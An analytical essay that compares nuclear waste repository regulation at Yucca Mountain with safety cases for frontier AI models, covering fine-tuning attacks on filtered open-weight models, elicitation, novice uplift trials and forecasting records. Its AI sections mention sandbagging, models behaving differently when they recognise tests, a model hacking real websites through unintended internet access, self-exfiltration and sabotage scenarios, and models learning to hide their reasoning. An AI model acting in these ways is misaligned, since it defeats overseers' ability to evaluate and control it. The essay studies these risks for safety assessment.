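| Prediction: "People there will receive 2 millirem" | Yes | Any clearly different dose, higher or lower |
| Bound: "Nobody will receive more than 2 millirem" | Yes | Any other person's higher dose |
| Worst case: "No possible way of life would give more than 2 millirem" | Yes | A possible way of life that would give more, even if nobody ever adopts it |
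| Conditional: "A person with the defined habits would receive 2 millirem" | No | Evidence that the packages, rock or water behave differently from the models |

Pigford described the subsistence farmer's dose as an upper bound, but the calculation assumes that future people will eat roughly what people eat now and respond to radiation in the same way. Under those assumptions, the farmer should receive the highest dose.

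To conclude that the repository is safe, a regulator also has to assume that real people will not live in ways that lead to much higher doses, or decide that protecting people with the defined habits is enough. The assumption is the kind of forecast the regulator had given up making, and the decision is a value judgment. The academy said it wanted to protect the vast majority of people without letting the unusual habits of a few determine whether a repository is acceptable.

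### Where the fixed assumptions fit badly

Future drillers might use a machine that cuts through an intact package without anyone noticing. They could then reach the waste after 500 years instead of 30,000, and it would contain more than twice as much plutonium-239 at the earlier date. DOE's conditional result would remain true because it assumes today's drilling methods, but it wouldn't cover this accident. DOE could calculate the consequences fairly easily by moving the borehole to the year 500, but the rule doesn't require this.

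DOE must account for changes in climate but assume that society stays the same. The academy thought a shift to a glacial climate within 10,000 years was probable, and several such shifts within a million years virtually certain. A cooler, wetter climate might attract more people and different crops. But under the rule, the defined person still eats the diet of a present-day desert town, and the assumed ways radionuclides reach people must suit an arid or semi-arid place.

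This combination may never occur, but it isn't clear whether it makes the calculated dose too high or too low. More people might pump more water and dilute the radionuclides, or they might grow more of their food with contaminated water. The academy also pointed out that the groundwater could already support many more people than live there, so nobody can predict the future population from the climate.

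The NRC also fixed some physical conditions for the period after 10,000 years. DOE may represent climate change by a constant flow of water through the rock at repository depth, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 41 millimetres a year and limits of 10 and 100. The mean is four to eight times the 1996 estimate for the site. This assumption has to be defended differently from the one about human habits, because the academy thought scientists could put reasonable limits on the effects of climate. Fixing the flow mainly keeps DOE and its opponents from having to argue about which climate to assume.

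The water demand is the clearest case where the chosen scenario may be milder than a plausible alternative. Suppose the contaminated part of the aquifer carries 300 acre-feet a year. Mixing that water into 3,000 acre-feet dilutes the radionuclides tenfold. A family whose small well reached only the contaminated part would receive ten times the calculated dose from drinking water. Such a family is plausible, since the NRC's own calculations in the mid-1990s used a farm family of three who took all their drinking water from a contaminated well.

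### What a convention can hide

In the last example, a 15-millirem limit with diluted water is as lenient, for drinking water, as a 150-millirem limit with undiluted water. Most people would notice if a regulator raised the limit to 150, but few would notice a water demand figure that had the same effect. Pigford made this objection to the statistical method, arguing that if leniency was justified, it would be "far better" to relax the dose limit itself.

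The academy wanted to keep the exposure assumptions from influencing the limit, and thought the EPA could do this by setting the limit first. But this order does not stop a regulator from choosing mild assumptions once it knows how strict the limit is.

A convention can also exclude a risk that is hard to deal with. The academy thought deliberate intrusion might be likely, since spent fuel could be a valuable source of energy. It left such cases out because it considered it "presumptuous" to protect future societies from their own conscious decisions. This is reasonable for people who know what they are digging up and accept the danger, but it is a poor reason to ignore their neighbours or the victims of someone who digs up the waste to hurt people.

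Defenders can reply that fixed assumptions make these choices public. If each developer forecast human behaviour itself, the choices would be scattered among hundreds of other inputs, and critics would suspect the developer of picking a future in which its site passed. The academy therefore wanted the regulator to choose the assumptions through a process in which anyone could comment. Nevada's residents can read in a few lines what diet and how much water DOE must assume.

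Fixed assumptions also make comparisons possible. If DOE calculates the dose to the same person for two package designs, any difference comes from the designs, not the person's habits. The comparison works less well between sites when the person has the habits of one particular town. The academy thought its borehole test would be most useful for choosing among sites, and conceded that the test had limited value at Yucca Mountain because Congress had already chosen the site.

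The approach still has support. In 2023 the American Nuclear Society committee, with Swift as lead author, recommended that new US standards continue to use a defined person who lives as people near the site do now. The committee also recommended keeping the intrusion test but revising it to suit other sites and designs.

The defence is stronger for the defined person's habits than for the omissions. Someone reading the NRC's rule can see how much water the person drinks, but not how large a dose the drillers would receive or what would happen in the year 500. The academy advised against specifying many scenarios because nobody could claim to have covered every reasonable future. That is a good reason to judge compliance by one scenario, but DOE could still publish the doses under a few others beside the official result.

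## Predictive claims in AI safety cases

When a company releases a new AI model, it has to judge whether the model will stay safe when people use it in ways the company has not tested. Some developers and researchers now set out that judgment in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry introduced the format in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Safety cases often inform decisions about whether to build or license something. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports a criticism that they give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review.

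*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, proposes how developers of advanced AI could write a safety case. The developer names the outcomes it wants to rule out, then argues that the chance of its systems causing a catastrophe during a stated "deployment window" is below some threshold, such as 0.1 percent. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is too weak to cause the catastrophe even with every restriction removed. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published a template for such arguments, cited in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a template about cyberattacks to show how an assessor might decide how much confidence to place in an inability argument.

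If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can argue instead that safeguards will keep people from misusing it. Either way, the developer is also predicting that what it found in testing will still be true when people use the model.

### Ability and safeguards in Anthropic's claims

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on both kinds of argument for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a model on 1 September, describes two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June, the company had called the same finding about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous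 models".

Anthropic argues that its model can't help people develop new weapons, but for known weapons it relies on safeguards. It releases the same model in two forms, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

A claim about safeguards can go out of date quickly. When a user asks Fable 5 certain questions about biology, the system switches to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August made these switches about 85 percent less frequent. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, but a test of the old safeguards can't show how well the new ones work. Anthropic can at least watch for misuse and respond. It has blocked scientists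 who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up most of this protection. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, remove the safeguards and train it further, and the developer can't see who does this. The developer's safety case therefore has to rest almost entirely on the model's inability to cause harm.

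### One claim, step by step

Suppose a developer claims that a model with publicly released weights will not give novices serious help with a biological weapon. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues set out, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. A team of testers lists the ways in which a novice could use the model to get such a weapon.
2. For each way, the team designs harmless "proxy tasks". If the model can't do these, it can't help with the real thing.
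3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material.
4. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will still fail the tasks after other people have modified it.
6. The testers are about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who would misuse the model.

The developer can test whether the model fails the tasks. The other steps depend on judgments about the tests and the testers, and the claim about later modifications is a forecast.

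The philosophers' critique of repository models mentions AI once. After writing that nobody can ever verify a model of a complex open system, Oreskes and colleagues added that "the same may be said of many biological, economic, and artificial intelligence models". They did not explain the remark. In 1994 they could have meant programs that imitated human reasoning, "expert systems" built from hand-written rules, or small neural networks. Such a program can represent a doctor's reasoning, for example, much as a groundwater model represents an aquifer, so it makes sense to ask whether the representation is true.

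The 1994 critique was written before today's chatbots existed, and the comparison works differently for them. In a safety case, the AI model corresponds to the repository, because it is what might do harm. The tests and the argument built on them correspond to the performance assessment. The critique therefore applies to the six steps above, whether or not anyone regards the AI model as a representation of the world.

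### Later training, tools and users

The developer can't specify who will download the model, what they will train it on, or what tools they will connect to it. This makes the system open in the 1994 paper's sense, but researchers have measured how much some of these unknowns matter.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data keeps the model ignorant of it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did badly on questions about such threats but no worse than an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

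The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for the full 10,000 training steps. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

This is good evidence of resistance to a casual attacker. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this was "not a very large amount", and that anyone able to do 100 training steps could probably do thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material, since the public test set and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. The developer can't control that obstacle, because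 it depends on what other people publish later.

Attackers also have an easier method, which is to supply the information themselves. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A second defence, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a passage could read it without the model. This reply is fair for simple facts but weaker for material a novice would need help to understand.

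Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the effects of filtering last longer, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Afterward, they fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. At about a billion weights, a model trained with filtering alone caught up after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, while one that also had the extra suppression took 2.09 million.

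That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the original training. O'Brien's models withstood far more, 305 million tokens. However, one team tested how well models predicted medical prose and the other tested how well they answered questions about biological threats, and their models and filters differed too. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

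It is also unclear how far these results extend to models trained on DNA or proteins instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a study designed to test this for proteins.

### Three explanations for a low score

A model may do badly on the proxy tasks because it lacks the ability, or because the testers failed to bring the ability out, for example by giving it poor instructions or too little computing time. A more advanced model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. All three explanations fit the same score, so this is another case of non-uniqueness.

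Fine-tuning on worked examples can help separate them. In a hypothetical case, testers start with the probabilities in the table's second column, then find that the model still scores badly after fine-tuning.

| Explanation for the low score | Probability before fine-tuning | Chance of a low score even after fine-tuning | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 60% | 100% | 85% |
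| The testers did not bring it out | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| The model withheld it | 10% | 50% | 7% |

The new test is informative because the three explanations predict different results. But the 20 and 50 percent figures are guesses, and Clymer and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning reveals an ability. It may fail to do so because there are too few examples, because the model can do the task in some other way, or because a sufficiently advanced model resists the training.

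Poor elicitation is a practical worry. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2 but questioned a test that gave the model one million tokens to analyse and design genetic sequences. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had received 2 to 10 times more resources, and suspected that the model could have done better with more tokens.

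Models trained on filtered data can also contain more information than their outputs show. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, with no fine-tuning, a simple statistical model applied to Evo 2's internal signals predicted some properties of viruses, including virulence, about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

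Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Clymer and colleagues gave the example of a proxy task in which a model must correctly answer more than 50 percent of a set of questions on bioweapons development. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on one widely used multiple-choice test of this kind, where random guessing would score 25 percent. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On an uncorrected test, a model that is good at guessing but badly prompted could get about the right score by accident, just as two wrong inputs can give the right water level.

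AI models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, so their behavior in tests may be a poor guide to how they behave when deployed.

### The trial with 153 novices

Giving models to novices is a better way to test whether the models help them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

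The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Of the people with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

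The result is evidence against the idea that a model's high scores on biology questions translate directly into practical skill. It is only weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but there were so few successes that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

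The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the models were useless. A trial like this would find no significant difference about 95 percent of the time if the models were useless, and 64 percent of the time if they doubled the odds of success. By Bayes' rule, the finding therefore shifts the balance towards "useless" by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.5. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

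The conditions also differed from those in the developer's claim. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, but they also barred participants from studying at home and ended the study after eight weeks. Nobody had fine-tuned the models for the work. Hong and colleagues say that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in some of the relevant work.

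The public also couldn't download the models in the trial. But O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that downloadable models tend to lag only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, people could download a model as capable as those in the trial by the summer of 2026. The trial's result may hold for that model, but a developer can't assume it holds for the next model.

One of the models was Claude Opus 4. In May 2025 Anthropic had turned on stricter protections for it because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. The trial doesn't show that this was a mistake, because Anthropic had put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe, as Shrader-Frechette wanted DOE to do at Yucca Mountain, and the trial would have had too little statistical power to meet that burden.

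### Whether tests would give warning of a sudden change

At a higher threshold, the burden of proof can instead fall on those who claim the threshold has been crossed. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that when a company defines only the dangerous end point, any missing evidence counts in favour of the threshold not having been crossed. DOE's 1992 evaluation had the same fault, because it treated a lack of evidence against the site as a finding that the site was suitable.

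In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence came from exercises that gave participants, some in teams of specialists, 16 hours to complete a difficult research task with the model's help. One task concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was.

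In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results from the company's system card and agrees that such a modest improvement probably did not cross the threshold. But he wants to know what higher number would have crossed it, and he doubts that the method would catch a step change in advance. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back.

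Steady progress on the steps of a project could produce a jump in how often the whole project succeeds. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a team using the model has the same chance of success at each step. If that chance is 50 percent, the whole project succeeds about 3 percent of the time. At 70 percent it succeeds about 17 percent of the time, and at 90 percent about 59 percent. Tracking the separate steps would therefore give more warning than tracking only completed projects, which would show almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise.

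This supports Clymer and colleagues' advice to test models on parts of a dangerous task and on easier versions of it, so the developer can see how much safety margin remains. These tests would not help if a new tool or method removed several obstacles at once. DOE faced a similar risk with its waste packages, because it had almost no corrosion data for the highest temperatures.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument about misaligned models, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. One limitation it lists is that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. An inability argument for biology has the same limitation.

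### Cheap tests and limited periods

AI developers can reply to much of this that they can test the actual model, copy it exactly, change one condition and test it again, whereas nobody can observe Yucca Mountain in the year 12,000. Such tests can also be quick. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took less than a day. If a test reveals a dangerous ability, developers can correct the problem before release, and if users find one later, developers can add the users' method to the next round of tests.

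This advantage makes the analogy with a repository much weaker for any failure that ordinary testing can reveal. But repeating one test many times doesn't cover what the test leaves out. Suppose a safeguard blocks all of 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests. Its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, because a safeguard with that rate would pass such a test 5 percent of the time. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million similar requests would get through. People who want to misuse a model will also search for the requests that work, so the real rate could be much higher.

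The tests closest to the question also take considerable time and effort. The trial with novices lasted eight weeks, and its results came out six months after it ended, when the companies already had newer models. Anthropic's CB-2 judgment likewise depends mostly on time-consuming work by a few specialists. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 thought fewer than ten specialists might have been involved, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons.

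A developer can also limit its claim to a fixed period. Under Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a safety case covers only the deployment window, and extending it requires a new assessment. A claim about the next six months is far easier to defend than one about 10,000 years. The developer can also require a large safety margin, as an engineer would. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2, an early and very weak language model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even though nobody can specify everything people might do with it.

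Six months may still be a long time in this field, since new training methods and tools can appear within weeks, whereas the rock under Nevada changes very little in a century. How much the conditions change during the period matters, rather than its length.

A time limit works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can then withdraw the model when the period ends, which it can't do with weights that people have already downloaded. DOE, by contrast, must keep the waste at Yucca Mountain retrievable for decades. If the developer of a downloadable model defends its claim for only one year, the claim doesn't cover the later years, when people will still have the model and probably better tools to use with it.

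## Which remedies from waste regulation work for AI safety cases

Waste regulators have spent decades deciding how far to rely on predictions that nobody can check in time. Researchers writing about AI safety cases don't seem to have drawn on that experience, so this comparison is new. The closest published work is *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023), which concerns a hypothetical robot that uses AI on a British nuclear site. A safety case for that robot is easier to argue than one for a chatbot, because the robot's surroundings are well controlled.

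### Support in proportion to reliance

The NRC and Swedish staff wanted a model to have more support when the safety argument relies on it more. An AI developer can apply the same rule by testing hardest the claims on which its conclusion most depends. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, similarly proposes that developers rank the doubts about a safety case by how likely each is to be right, how much it would lower confidence in the conclusion, and how much work it would take to resolve. Developers would still have to decide for themselves when to stop, because AI has no equivalent of the standards that govern testing of aircraft software.

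Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence each claim needs. Their example was a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that must all hold. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, a developer needs 99.3 percent confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion is only about 70 percent. They doubt that developers can reach 99.3 percent for claims about future events. The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. The target might be easier to meet if several different arguments supported the same claim.

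They suggest getting these probabilities from a panel of language models acting as experts. Outsiders could repeat the exercise, which they can't do with an engineer's private judgment. But models trained on much the same text may share a mistake, so their agreement could be no better evidence than the hydrologists' agreement was at Yucca Mountain.

Anthropic states its confidence in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development as "very low", partly based on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The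 rule is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch between confidence and evidence, but here an outside reviewer had to point it out.

### Outside evidence and rival explanations

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of evidence from outside Anthropic's argument: its own tests had since indicated that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do such research, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. The technical review board had asked DOE for independent evidence too, but AI developers can get it more easily, since outsiders can test the actual model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and found it a step up from earlier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). But such evidence can come late. METR published its review about three months after Opus 4.6 was released.

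Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review its August 2026 risk report, with access to internal documents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Such reviews are quick and can evidently find faults, but they aren't independent, because a flaw in how Anthropic trains its models could affect the reviewer too.

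Waste regulators also require developers to consider rival models that fit the same data. For AI, that means asking what else could have produced a result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations then rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

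Mythos Preview may have been much better at finding flaws than older models, or older models might have found them too with the same spending, as Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI could not tell from public evidence which explanation was right. The curl result somewhat supports the second, because Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of this heavily audited software only one minor flaw and four false alarms.

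A developer could tell the two explanations apart by running the old and new models with the same code and the same budget. This remedy fails when the rival explanation is that the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, because every rerun is also a test.

### Bounds and agreed scenarios

The best pessimistic bounds for a repository rest on a physical limit, such as how much of a radionuclide it contains. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on access, since a model with no route to the internet can't attack a website, however capable it is. But someone has to check that the route is closed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that in one Anthropic evaluation the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that it hacked real websites in three incidents.

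In August, Anthropic allowed for error in a different way. It raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". This was sensible, but nobody can tell how much margin one step on a verbal scale provides. The NRC's advisory committee made much the same complaint about the pessimistic assumptions in DOE's assessment.

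One remedy is to agree on a set of threat scenarios. Anthropic uses a list of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. A fixed list makes successive reports easier to compare. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out these eight doesn't rule out others, especially if the developer has prepared specifically for the eight. An outside body could partly answer this by keeping some scenarios secret until the developer has finished its safety case.

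It also matters who can change the scenarios. The NRC fixed DOE's by rule, but Anthropic writes its own. Its CB-2 threshold, for new weapons, used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but the company narrowed it to AI that can replace scarce experts. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's assessment, its models may provide significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but it could make the test easier to pass without visibly changing the limit, as the generous water demand did at Yucca Mountain.

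### Forecasts that have come due

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case with confidence in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, and the past is a fair guide, people can be 95 percent confident in the next one. Repository modellers will never have such a record, but AI forecasters are building one because their forecasts can be checked within months.

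The first five forecasts in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They are medians from a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecasting about a year ahead. Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting market, made the sixth in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, after one model had reached 38 percent. The last comes from an expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

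| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its weapons risk level from "medium" to "high" in 2025 | 30% chance | It did |
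| Score of 90% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026 | 4% chance | 97.6% in September 2026, on a revised version |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The 2025 forecasts of test scores were fairly good, though one was too high. The forecasts of danger were less accurate. Besides the weapons level, the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own. The median probabilities were 60 and 65 percent, and OpenAI raised both levels.

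A standard way to score such forecasts is to average the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Here that gives (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3, or about 0.26. Lower is better, and answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the contrast resembles the Arkansas River case, where hydrologists predicted the water levels well and the salinity badly. A safety case depends on how dangerous the AI system is, and test scores are only a guide to that.

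Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, shows how fast a forecast can go out of date. When Epoch AI announced it in July 2025, the best score was 6.25 percent. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* opened the same day, and traders thought a best score of 10 to 20 percent was most likely by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records a later score of 13 percent. For the end of 2026, traders thought 60 to 70 percent was most likely. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2025 that only 23 percent of experts expected AI to master FrontierMath as a whole by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

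Other forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament did so on several tests, and that proven forecasters did so most. In August, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, scored ten of the predictions she had made in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead, though it still couldn't organise a wedding for 100 guests. She also notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

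These post-audits have a problem that well measurements mostly avoid: the tests keep changing or running out of hard enough tasks. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), so some of the later rise in Tier 4 scores may reflect better questions rather than better models. In January Cotra had also forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A month later the estimate for the newest model was about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised her forecast to over 100 hours and doubted that her colleagues could build a test to measure performance on tasks that long.

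The wording of a forecast can also make its score misrepresent what happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave a 2 percent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027. His main reason was that the prize's organisers wait at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. Under that rule, they could not recognise a proof published in 2026 until 2028, so Mayland's forecast could count as right even if AI had found the proof. If a danger threshold had a similar rule, the danger could arrive before the threshold officially counted as crossed.

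The length of time a safety case covers should account for forecast errors. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Suppose a developer's trend line puts a dangerous ability nine months away, and the developer claims safety for the next six. If a new model arrives seven months ahead of trend, the ability is only two months away. The developer could shorten the claim or test for the ability more often, but it needs a record of past forecast errors to know how much margin to leave.

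Developers could build that record by publishing dated predictions with each safety case, such as the next model's score on a dangerous task or the chance that outsiders will defeat a safeguard within three months. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report assesses misalignment risk only from present models, and he would like it to project future risk too.

The predictions have to concern events common enough to test. Six months without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9 percent if the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 0.1 percent, and 95 percent if the chance is 5 percent. By Bayes' rule, six months without a catastrophe therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.05.

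### Claims that testing later changed

Continued testing after approval has already led Anthropic to revise some of its claims. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also excluded this traffic from any review. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's February risk report had not considered these platforms.

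Anthropic later had a model search every message people had sent. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that had not come from its own teams or from safety tests, along with a sample of the others. They found no clear misuse, but Anthropic changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other gaps of this kind had become more likely.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) records a much faster correction. Three days after publishing a risk assessment of Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a longer-lasting error, which had affected two earlier models before Mythos. In Mythos, it exposed about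 8 percent of the model's written reasoning to the system that rewards the model in training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.

Monitoring finds only what somebody records and examines. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote that the earliest incident the company had disclosed went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The NRC can order DOE to run further tests, but OpenAI's decision to publish is what prompted Anthropic's review.

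Developers can also state in advance when a safety argument will stop applying. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) listed the conditions under which its argument would also cover a later model, and found that Opus 4.1 met them. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low, although one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence.

### When nobody can recall the model

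These later corrections are useful because the developer can still act when it finds a problem. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes. No developer can do the same for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Monitoring might reveal an error in that model's safety case, but the developer could use the finding only to improve the safety case for the next model.

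The evidence for a downloadable model therefore has to be strong enough before release, with a wider margin to allow for later tools and training. If Opus 4.6's weights had been public from the start, METR's reason for accepting Anthropic's conclusion about the model would have come about three months too late.

A staged release would make some of the later remedies available in time. The developer could run the model on its own computers for several months, publish predictions about what users and outside testers will manage to do with it, and release the weights only if those predictions hold. But ordinary users of a hosted model can't modify it freely, so the trial wouldn't test the most important change that release brings. Outside testers would need access to the weights under secure conditions, with enough time and money to train the model as a determined attacker would.

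Other people can sometimes limit the harm when the developer can't. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, software companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. A company can sometimes send out a software fix within days, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly. A safety claim about biological weapons therefore needs more support before a model's release than one about hacking.
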